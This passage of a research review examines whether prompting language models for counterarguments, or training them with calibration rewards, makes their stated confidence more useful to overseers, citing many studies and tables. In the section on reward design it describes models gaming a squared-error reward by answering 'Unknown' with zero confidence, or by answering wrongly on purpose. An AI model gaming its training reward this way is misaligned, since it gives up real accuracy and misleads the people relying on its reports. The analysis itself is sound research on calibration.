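These examples fit the neglect view very well, because the model plainly had the contrary evidence and hadn't used it. But they are only illustrations, because Hills did not score accuracy or ask for probabilities. Hills ran each case more than ten times and found similar responses, including from three other companies' models. All three cases began with a flawed answer. If the model raises equally convincing doubts about good answers, the overseer learns nothing from them. Hills cites the experiment by Herzog and Hertwig as a human precedent, although White and Antonakis found no advantage for the instruction in the same data.

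Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did measure confidence in *CritiCal*, with discouraging results. They had four models look for ambiguities and gaps in their reasoning and revise their confidence, up to five times in a row. On average, calibration and discrimination got worse on factual questions and improved slightly in mathematics. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's expected calibration error rose from 0.195 to 0.238 on one set of factual questions. Repeated critique made the Llama model less and less confident and the Qwen model more and more confident.

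Defenders of the technique can fairly reply that asking a model to reassess its reasoning isn't the same as asking for counterarguments, since the model may conclude that its reasoning was fine. But more pointed requests don't clearly work better. When Kaddour and colleagues told a coding agent to look for bugs, its estimates fell by about the same amount for good fixes as for bad ones.

### Forecasts with reasons for and against

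The largest comparison of such prompts comes from forecasting, where the model's answer is itself a probability. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts against a plain request for a forecast. Four models from 2024 answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections and interest rate changes. The researchers preregistered the analysis. The table shows how some prompts changed the Brier score and how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

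| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Mean distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| List reasons for and against | −0.009 | 15.2 points |
| Imagine that the event did and didn't happen, and explain each | −0.008 | 15.4 points |
| Critique your own forecast | −0.004 | 16.5 points |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

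Only the last of these changes was statistically significant, and it was for the worse. A simpler analysis found a slightly larger benefit from the first two prompts, but that benefit was not significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. The data don't rule out a small benefit. The reported statistics imply that the true effect of listing reasons for and against probably lies between an improvement of 0.020 and a worsening of 0.002. That range excludes an improvement as large as the 0.037 that Koriat and colleagues found when people listed every reason they could think of.

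Surprisingly, the forecasts also moved away from 50%. They should have moved towards it if models took a request for contrary reasons as a hint to be less sure. An explicit warning about overconfidence had almost no effect, and people in earlier experiments ignored similar warnings too. The plain forecasts were already quite close to 50%, so there may have been little overconfidence to correct.

The effect may also have been small because the models listed reasons on both sides before making a forecast. In the 1980 study, the people who wrote one reason for each answer before choosing didn't improve either. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt was significantly better than the plain request. These models are now old, and newer ones could respond differently.

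### Reasoning that considers alternatives

None of these studies had a control group in which the model argued for its answer, though such a group was one of the main strengths of the 1980 study. The nearest substitute is ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which often amounts to a case for one answer. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models are more confident when they reason before choosing an answer than when they answer directly, and that the increase is larger when the answer is wrong. The added confidence made calibration worse for most models.

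A second comparison points the other way. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 list relevant facts and their sources, reason about them and then answer. This reduced ECE by 23.5%, although the prompt didn't ask for counterarguments. They derived confidence from token probabilities, so the result may not apply to stated confidence. They also found that the prompt led the model to mention concerns, such as a lack of evidence, and that its confidence was lower when it did. Some facts may therefore have worked as counterarguments.

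The results are much better when the reasoning explores alternatives. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they often try other approaches and go back on earlier steps. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The paper prints identical figures for two of the six, so the exact count may be off.)

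Better accuracy doesn't explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 got fewer answers right than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), yet its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). Yoon and colleagues also tested the cause more directly by removing the exploration of alternatives from the reasoning, which made calibration worse. Ordinary models improved when the prompt included examples of reasoning that explored alternatives. Prompting a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little.

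This is good evidence that considering alternatives improves models' confidence estimates, and some of it comes from prompting alone. It also suggests that alternatives help most while the model is still deciding on an answer. If so, asking for counterarguments may add less to current reasoning models, which already consider alternatives without being asked.

### Looking for evidence against a guess

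Counterarguments may also help models decide what evidence to look for. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects that the numbers go up by two might try 8, 10, 12 and learn little from hearing that it fits the rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown the guess was wrong. Many people mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess.

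Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models a similar task, with 45 rounds to guess the rule and test a new triple. They then added two instructions developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement.

The paper reports that the instructions raised the average rate of discovery from 42% to 56%, but those figures match the averages for the six reasoning models. Across all eleven models, the paper's results average about 32% without the instructions and 39% with them. The reasoning models also proposed more triples that contradicted their guesses. For the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B, success rose from 41% to about 60% with either instruction. The five non-reasoning models had mixed results, and the two-rule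 instruction made three of them worse.

These results cover how the models searched and whether they succeeded at the task, not how confident they were. A model succeeded if any of its guesses over the 45 rounds was right, so it didn't have to identify which guess was right. Models can also improve without testing their guesses in a less one-sided way. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models raised their success even though their testing became more one-sided.

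Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour permanent through distillation. They collected triples and reasoning from models given the opposite-property instruction, then trained models on these outputs to produce similar tests without the instruction. Models trained on their own outputs did about as well as they had with the instruction. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs almost tripled its success rate.

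The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on a different task, in which models had to work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. They did not do as well as models that received the instruction directly. With the instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B went from 57% to 86% on this task.

The trained models also got better at correcting mistakes in competition mathematics. With up to five retries, the share of problems Qwen3 8B solved from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 33% before training to 60% after. On a harder set, it rose from 30% to 40%. The gains for the 32B model were small and not significant. On both sets, the researchers told the model each time its answer was wrong, whereas an overseer would need the model to notice the mistake by itself.

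## The case that a model's stated confidence does not follow its arguments

A language model can write a persuasive case against its own answer and then state a confidence that depends little on that case. Sceptics of prompting think this is common, first because a fluent model can argue against anything, so its counterarguments may be poor evidence that an answer is wrong, and second because stated confidence seems to depend on other things, such as whose answer it is and the wording of the question. A model might also treat a request for counterarguments as a hint that it is wrong, as people may do.

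### When a counterargument is evidence

A counterargument should lower confidence only if it is easier to make against a wrong answer than against a right one. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the odds after the model finds a strong counterargument:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{strong counterargument}\mid\text{right answer})}{P(\text{strong counterargument}\mid\text{wrong answer})}$$

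A model with 0.8 confidence in an answer puts the odds that the answer is right at 4 to 1. If the model finds strong counterarguments to 90% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones, finding one should halve those odds to 2 to 1 and lower its confidence to 0.67. If it finds them for 90% of both, its confidence should stay at 0.8, however convincing the counterargument sounds.

Failing to find a counterargument is also evidence. In the first case, the search would fail for 10% of wrong answers and 55% of right ones, so confidence should rise to 0.96 when it fails. If the initial 0.8 was accurate, average confidence stays there, but it falls by about 0.10 on wrong answers and rises by about 0.03 on right ones. An overconfident model would find counterarguments more often than it expected, so its average confidence should fall, but still mostly on wrong answers. The coding agents that Kaddour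 and colleagues told to look for bugs did not show this pattern.

A fluent model may be close to the second case. If a prompt requires a counterargument, the model will write one for every answer, so the existence of a counterargument is no evidence that the answer is wrong.

Defenders can reply that the quality of the counterargument matters. Any objection to a right answer must contain a mistake or miss the point, and a model that notices this can keep its confidence high. Researchers could test this by having a model write the best counterargument it can to several hundred answers, then rate how strong each one is without knowing which answers are right. For the reply to hold, counterarguments to wrong answers would have to get higher ratings, and stronger counterarguments would have to lower confidence more among answers that started with the same confidence. Koriat and colleagues made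 a similar comparison for people and found that confidence was unrelated to the strength of the contrary reasons. A published version for models is hard to find.

### Reviewers that can accept an answer

The closest data come from experiments in which a model can accept or reject answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. The same model then reviewed each solution without seeing the correct answer, and accepted it or rejected it with a written critique. It rejected 85% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones. A model from another company, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones.

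The table shows what these rates would mean for an answer that starts at 0.8, alongside the two imaginary cases.

| Case | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Confidence after an objection | Confidence after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, informative | 90% | 45% | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Imaginary, uninformative | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flash-Lite reviewing itself | 85% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.95 |
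| gpt-oss-20b reviewing Flash-Lite | 56% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Flash-Lite's objections to its own work were therefore informative, which counts against the strongest form of the sceptical argument. But Flash-Lite could also accept a solution, which a model that must argue against its answer cannot do. A prompt would probably be more useful if it let the model report that it found no good counterargument instead of requiring it to give one.

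Flash-Lite then received each critique and could revise its solution. It changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers it had rejected, but only 3 of the 18 right ones. This difference may have little to do with the critiques, although it is what one would expect if Flash-Lite could tell good critiques from bad ones. A model that can't solve a problem will often get a different answer on a second attempt anyway, while one that can solve it will usually get the same answer again. Also, only nine of the 32 changed answers became right.

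How convincing a false objection can be also depends on the task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), model critics responded to proposed answers. Made-up objections were hard to make plausible on puzzles where a rule had to fit several worked examples, but easy on programming problems, where the reviewer read an account of what the code did without running it. The critics' more common mistake was endorsing wrong answers, so models don't always object too much.

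Reviewers seem to do best when they can check everything on the page. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a model reviewed small argument diagrams. It found nearly all the defects the researchers had planted and objected to only 11 of 112 correct diagrams, though planted defects are probably easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. If objections are least informative when they are hard to check, they will be least useful on many of the answers where an overseer most needs help.

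### Whose answer it is

Even informative counterarguments won't help if the model's stated confidence depends mainly on something other than the arguments. One influence is whether the answer appears to be the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer shown either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They used three methods to get the model's confidence in that answer, and repeated the test with GPT-5.2. The table shows how many points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

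| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability that the answer is true | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is for the phrases. The effect varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

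The answers were identical in both versions, so their content can't explain the difference. A wish to please the user can't explain it either, because that would have raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat having given an answer as a sign that they were sure of it. This would be reasonable if the models had chosen the answers, but the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own, including those it would not have picked. The models' confidence in the four options then added up to 198% to 315% on average, depending on the measure, compared with 135% to 243% when the options were presented as the user's. Part of the effect may come from wording, since the researchers asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

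Prompts for counterarguments usually leave the original answer in the model's own earlier reply, so the counterargument has to overcome this extra confidence. Some evidence suggests that criticism often fails to do so. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against the other's criticism, and a model that gave in often became more confident in its new answer than it had been in the old one. Staying confident is reasonable if the criticism was weak, so this result alone doesn't show that the models ignored good arguments. The debates also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence, so arguments can change a model's answer.

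A model may also respond more to being told that it is wrong than to the reasons why. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that, in a test on 20 correct answers from each model, critiques of the reasoning did not lead GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.2 to abandon any of them unless the prompt also said that the answer was wrong. This is partly reassuring, since a sound answer should survive a critique. But when a prompt both critiques the reasoning and says the answer is wrong, researchers can easily attribute a change to the critique when the model was responding to the verdict.

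### A circuit for high confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of overconfidence inside two small models with about 3 billion parameters each. The models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and left the rest of the text unchanged. In some cases the model's confidence then dropped sharply, which means it had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one.

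The researchers used these cases to trace which parts of the network favoured high numbers over low ones. They found a small set of connected parts, called a circuit, in the middle and later layers. The circuit contained less than 0.6% of the network's connections. Keeping only those connections preserved most of the preference for high numbers, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Largely the same parts were involved across three sets of questions.

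Damping the most important parts made both models much better calibrated on a full set of questions about little-known facts. With the best setting for each model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama and from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen. A larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved by a similar amount.

This suggests that part of a model's stated confidence comes from a general tendency to give high numbers, whether or not the answer is right. If so, a sound counterargument could have little effect on the number. But the evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues found the circuit using only wrong answers and did not test whether counterarguments weaken it. The circuit might well respond to earlier text, including counterarguments.

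The improvement is also mostly a step from Reporter A to Reporter B. Llama's Brier score fell from 0.495 to 0.161. Calibration error contributed at least 0.325 to the original score (the square of Llama's original ECE), so at least nine tenths of the improvement came from better calibration and very little from better discrimination. We would expect this if the same adjustment were applied to every question.

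### The wording of the reasoning

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in models' reasoning that were associated with high or low confidence. They used seven models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions, and measured confidence mainly by the token probability of the chosen option. "Maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, as were some phrases containing "wait" or "hmm". Phrases about checking for mistakes or being stuck were associated with lower confidence. If the words themselves cause these differences, a counterargument full of "maybe" and "perhaps" could make a model more confident.

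However, the phrases may just reflect the type of question. "Denote" and "subtract" were associated with low confidence, and both are surely more common in mathematics problems. The researchers therefore told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. ECE fell for six of the seven models, for example from 0.329 to 0.205 for Qwen2.5, and didn't change for the seventh.

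But when the researchers told the models to use those phrases, ECE also fell for five of the seven. It should have risen if the phrases caused overconfidence. Telling Qwen2.5 to avoid the phrases raised its accuracy from 27% to 50%, so the instruction must have changed much more than the model's word choice. The main prompt mentioned overconfidence, which could have worked as a hint. The experiment shows that instructions about wording can shift confidence, but it is weak evidence that particular words do.

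Other studies have found shifts in confidence without any new argument. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in different but equivalent words, stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked models' confidence over several turns of conversation. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and the changes depended on how far the conversation had gone, not on evidence. A different measure, the token probability that the answer is true, hardly moved when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer, but it did move when someone contradicted the model with a rival answer. Whether confidence seems to follow the evidence can therefore depend on how researchers measure it.

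Longer reasoning can also raise confidence in mistakes. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that on questions models got wrong however much they reasoned, more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is compatible with the better calibration that Yoon and colleagues found in reasoning models, because reasoning could improve calibration overall and still make a model surer of the mistakes it fails to correct.

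Stated confidence can be useful even though it is sensitive to wording. In the two models that Meyer and colleagues tested, it still separated right answers from wrong ones well. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that counterarguments add anything, because the useful information was already there when the model first answered. If confidence changes by only a few points after a counterargument, rewording alone might have produced the change, so an experiment needs a control prompt of similar length that doesn't ask for a counterargument.

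### Debiasing instructions and multiple estimates

Two larger studies tested whether other remedies for human bias work on models. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models tasks that tend to bias people, such as estimating a product's chance of failure after reading about a similar product that failed. The debiasing instruction for these judgement tasks was to "think carefully and base your decision only on the objective facts" and expected outcomes, and to evaluate all options fairly.

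On average, this made the models' judgements 4.4 percentage points less accurate. The effect ranged from a 7.7-point gain for the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events) to a 21.0-point loss for hyperbolic discounting (an excessive preference for immediate rewards). A judgement counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer without the biasing information, so an instruction that changed the answer for some other reason would also count as harmful.

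The researchers used different instructions for other types of bias. On questions that invite social stereotypes, they told models to use only the given facts and to answer "Unknown" if unsure, and accuracy rose by 5.9 points. The largest improvement, 40.5 points, was on a measure of how little models favoured the first option in a list. For that test, the prompt said the options were in random order, but the researchers also shuffled them, which could account for some of the improvement.

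None of these instructions included a request for a counterargument. They are closer to telling someone to be fair and unbiased, which Lord and colleagues found less effective for people than telling them to consider the opposite. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on general appeals, but not evidence for or against more specific requests.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a remedy closer to asking people for a second guess. Models gave five estimates and weighted each by how likely it was to be right, and Jhang compared the weighted average with a single estimate. The preregistered study, from November 2026, tested newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on five kinds of bias, including anchoring and hindsight bias.

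Only 11 of the 45 planned tests confirmed an effect in either direction. At least six of those 11 examined something other than the effect of asking for several estimates instead of one, such as whether models rate related statements differently when they see them together. Asking for several estimates also increased some errors. In one task, models were told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one raised gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 points, apparently because it became less sure that the event had happened, and lowered Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points.

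Models may also lack the bias that a remedy designed for people is meant to correct. When Jhang told models the outcome of a situation and asked them to set it aside, four of the model settings rated that outcome as slightly less likely than they had without knowing it. This is the opposite of hindsight bias, so a remedy that lowered their estimates further would make them worse.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the form of the request can affect error more than the weighting itself. Asking models for weights as well as estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Applying the weights to estimates the models had already written changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. This fits the view that models' numbers depend on how they are asked for them. But the study tested multiple estimates, not counterarguments, and the models did not have to give reasons for their estimates.

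### Remedies without counterarguments

If stated confidence depends so much on how researchers ask for it, changing the question may work better than adding arguments. The simplest change, based on the own-answer effect, is for an evaluator to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be right. For the six open models, ECE was on average 0.10 to 0.26 lower when the answer came from the user, depending on the measure of confidence.

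This takes only one extra request and gives a separate number for each answer, which an overseer can use to sort them. However, the test covered all four options to each question, three of which were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence dropped most clearly on wrong answers, which is encouraging, but they didn't measure discrimination separately.

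Another remedy is to ask for confidence before the model has an answer to defend. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed models ten science questions at a time, asked how many they could answer correctly, and collected the answers in a separate request. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert levels. The table compares this prompt's average ECE across the nine sets with the results of three other prompts.

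| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | Several guesses with probabilities | Number right out of ten, after answering | Number right out of ten, without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because both prompts ask for a single number for ten questions. Calibration was better for all three models when they didn't answer first. It was also better than with several guesses, the closest thing to a counterargument in the study. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58% reduction in average ECE compared with the first column, but it seems to have swapped two models' averages. Its detailed results give 58% for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o.)

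The improvement came mainly from hard questions. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right, ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171 for Llama and from 0.042 to 0.171 for Claude. With so few wrong answers, most of the new error must be underconfidence. An overseer can also use one number for ten answers only to choose which batches to check, not which answers to check within a batch.

A third approach is to announce a reward for abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The points appeared only in the prompt and did not affect training. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when p is above 0.7. The prompt also asked models to state their confidence and listed principles such as telling the truth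 and not making assumptions without evidence.

A model can look more reliable just by refusing more questions, so the researchers asked for a best guess whenever a model abstained. They calculated the share of wrong answers it had withheld minus the share of right ones. On average across three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on this measure than the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. Telling models to say "I don't know" when unsure worked much less predictably, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when given this instruction.

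For GPT-5 mini, the strongest alternative, which ranked answers by stated confidence and withheld the lowest, scored slightly better than I-CALM (0.48 against 0.44). With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld about 44 of every 100 answers, of which about 35 would have been wrong. But only 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, and they earned 0.29 points each on average, so it would have scored more by saying "I don't know" every time. The announced rewards made the model more cautious, but not enough to follow the 0.7 threshold they implied. An overseer who can see the stated confidence could do at least as well with this model by choosing the threshold themselves.

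## The case for training confidence against outcomes

The rewards for abstaining in I-CALM existed only in the prompt, so a model lost nothing by ignoring them. Developers could instead build rewards into training by comparing a model's stated confidence with whether its answers were right, over thousands of questions, and reinforcing the responses that score best. On this view, calibration comes from the scoring, and counterarguments are at most a tool the model may learn to use. The people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training study also became better calibrated through feedback, without listing any reasons.

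### Why ordinary rewards discourage doubt

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A model with probability p of being right averages p, whatever confidence it states. Saying "I don't know" scores 0, so a wild guess never scores lower and sometimes scores higher.

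*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, which it credits to Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering scores better than abstaining on average only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. But a single threshold teaches a model only when to abstain. An overseer with time to check 40 answers out of 100 needs to know which 40 are most doubtful.

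### A reward for accurate confidence

To train the number itself, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence q from the ordinary reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer earns −q². The squared error is the Brier score for a single answer, which rewards stating one's true chance of being right, and the point for a right answer doesn't change that. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward E changes with q at the rate

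$$\frac{dE}{dq}=2p(1-q)-2(1-p)q=2(p-q)$$

The best choice is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the point for a right answer, a model could score better by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right. An honest attempt, reported with 40% confidence, earns 0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing. If the point were removed, the honest attempt would earn −0.24 on average, which is worse than the deliberate mistake.

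Models learn to exploit a reward based on squared error alone. When Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. The model could get a perfect Brier score by giving answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

If a right answer still earns the same point but the squared error counts double, a model scores better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 0.5. On one set of questions about supplied documents, training with this reward gave 53% accuracy on the easiest questions and 10% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% for the right-or-wrong reward. The weight that Damani and colleagues use gave 63% and 20%.

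### What RLCR does

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes four things in order:

1. its reasoning;
2. its answer;
3. an analysis of its uncertainty;
4. its confidence, from 0 to 1.

For factual questions, the prompt asked the model to point out specific places where its thinking could be wrong and to mention other approaches that might lead to different answers. This is close to asking for counterarguments, except that the model could also say it found no further uncertainties.

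For example, when asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the trained model gave a wrong name, noted that the person was not well known in the field, and stated a confidence of 25%. A model trained only on right and wrong answers gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained separate models on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results on ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both necessary paragraphs present, and on three sets of mathematics problems. The separate classifier is a second model that learned to predict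 whether the first model's answers were right.

| Questions | Training | Share right | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | The same, plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
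| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | The same, plus separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

On HotpotQA, Reporter A, the model with the right-or-wrong reward, was almost certain of every answer but got 37% wrong, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

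It also improved discrimination, though this contributed much less to the Brier score. By a rough calculation, better calibration accounted for about 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement and higher resolution for 0.03, while lower accuracy caused a tiny loss. Discrimination was better on questions with missing paragraphs, where the AUROC was 0.80. A model can probably detect missing evidence more easily than a mistake in its own reasoning.

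Scoring confidence does not guarantee discrimination. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues took the model that had already been through right-or-wrong training and applied the squared-error reward only to its analysis and confidence. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had changed from Reporter A to something very like Reporter B.

### Getting models to try low numbers

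A model can learn from this reward only if it sometimes states a number other than its usual one. If it states 0.95 on nearly every attempt, it will rarely receive the higher reward that 0.4 would have earned. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent models stated confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of their attempts at a set of training problems. They also proved that, for a simplified model, training pushes the model towards or away from a number in proportion to how often the model states it.

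In one study, training Qwen3 8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had found a similar weakness when they trained Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA. AUROC was only 0.58 with RLCR, compared with 0.53 with the right-or-wrong reward.

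In some cases, confidence hardly changes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3 14B with a similar reward. In the longest run, mean confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were only lightly tuned, so better settings might have worked. Training the same model to imitate example confidence statements reduced ECE to 0.031 without reinforcement learning.

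Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, also begins with imitation. They have the model answer each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 30 times out of 50, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. Across all 50 answers, the average target is still 0.6, the model's success rate.

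Wang and colleagues then choose equal numbers of examples for each confidence target, so that the model trains on low confidence as often as high. It learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the right answers. They then apply reinforcement learning as usual. They report better calibration and discrimination, at similar accuracy, with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

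In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) changed the reward instead. The model gives one confidence score for its answer and another for its reasoning. After a right answer, it loses reward if the two scores differ. After a wrong answer, it loses reward for confidence in its reasoning. The table compares this method's results on mathematics problems with those of RLCR.

| Model | Share right | AUROC | ECE |
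|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.8% → 56.5% | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.76 → 0.83 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| Llama 8B | 52.1% → 56.7% | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

RLCR discriminated fairly well between right and wrong answers here on Qwen3 8B, so the failure that Wang and colleagues saw is not universal. But RLCR left Llama's accuracy well below the 59.5% it had reached with the right-or-wrong reward. The proof that accuracy and calibration don't conflict applies to the best possible model, which training may not reach.

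Because of the extra penalties, the model does best by stating less than its true chance of being right, a side effect that Lee and Lee do not discuss when presenting the method. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of 0.4 for the answer and 0.2 for the reasoning. Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from this push towards lower confidence, which helps as long as the model is overconfident. The push can't easily explain the higher AUROC for Qwen3 8B.

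### Training that leads models to check themselves

If models can discover counterarguments as a tool, training on confidence alone should sometimes produce them. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found something like this. They had two small models answer each of a set of school mathematics problems ten times, then trained the models to reproduce only the share of right answers as their confidence. The training did not reward or demonstrate any particular way of reasoning.

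On new problems from the same set, ECE for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. Accuracy also rose, from 68.7% to 71.3%. The model began to write phrases like "let me double-check", mostly in responses where it then stated low confidence. GPT-4.1 classified 20% of responses as containing such checks, up from under 1.5%.

In a control with random target numbers, Llama's ECE was only about 0.05 worse than with the real targets, so around two thirds of the improvement in calibration did not depend on the targets being right. Much of the gain seems to have come from the model no longer stating high confidence every time. However, its answers were about 49 tokens shorter than with the real targets, which removed most of the added length, so the longer reasoning seems to depend on learning which questions are hard. Checking a calculation isn't quite the same as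 arguing against an answer, but it can serve the same purpose.

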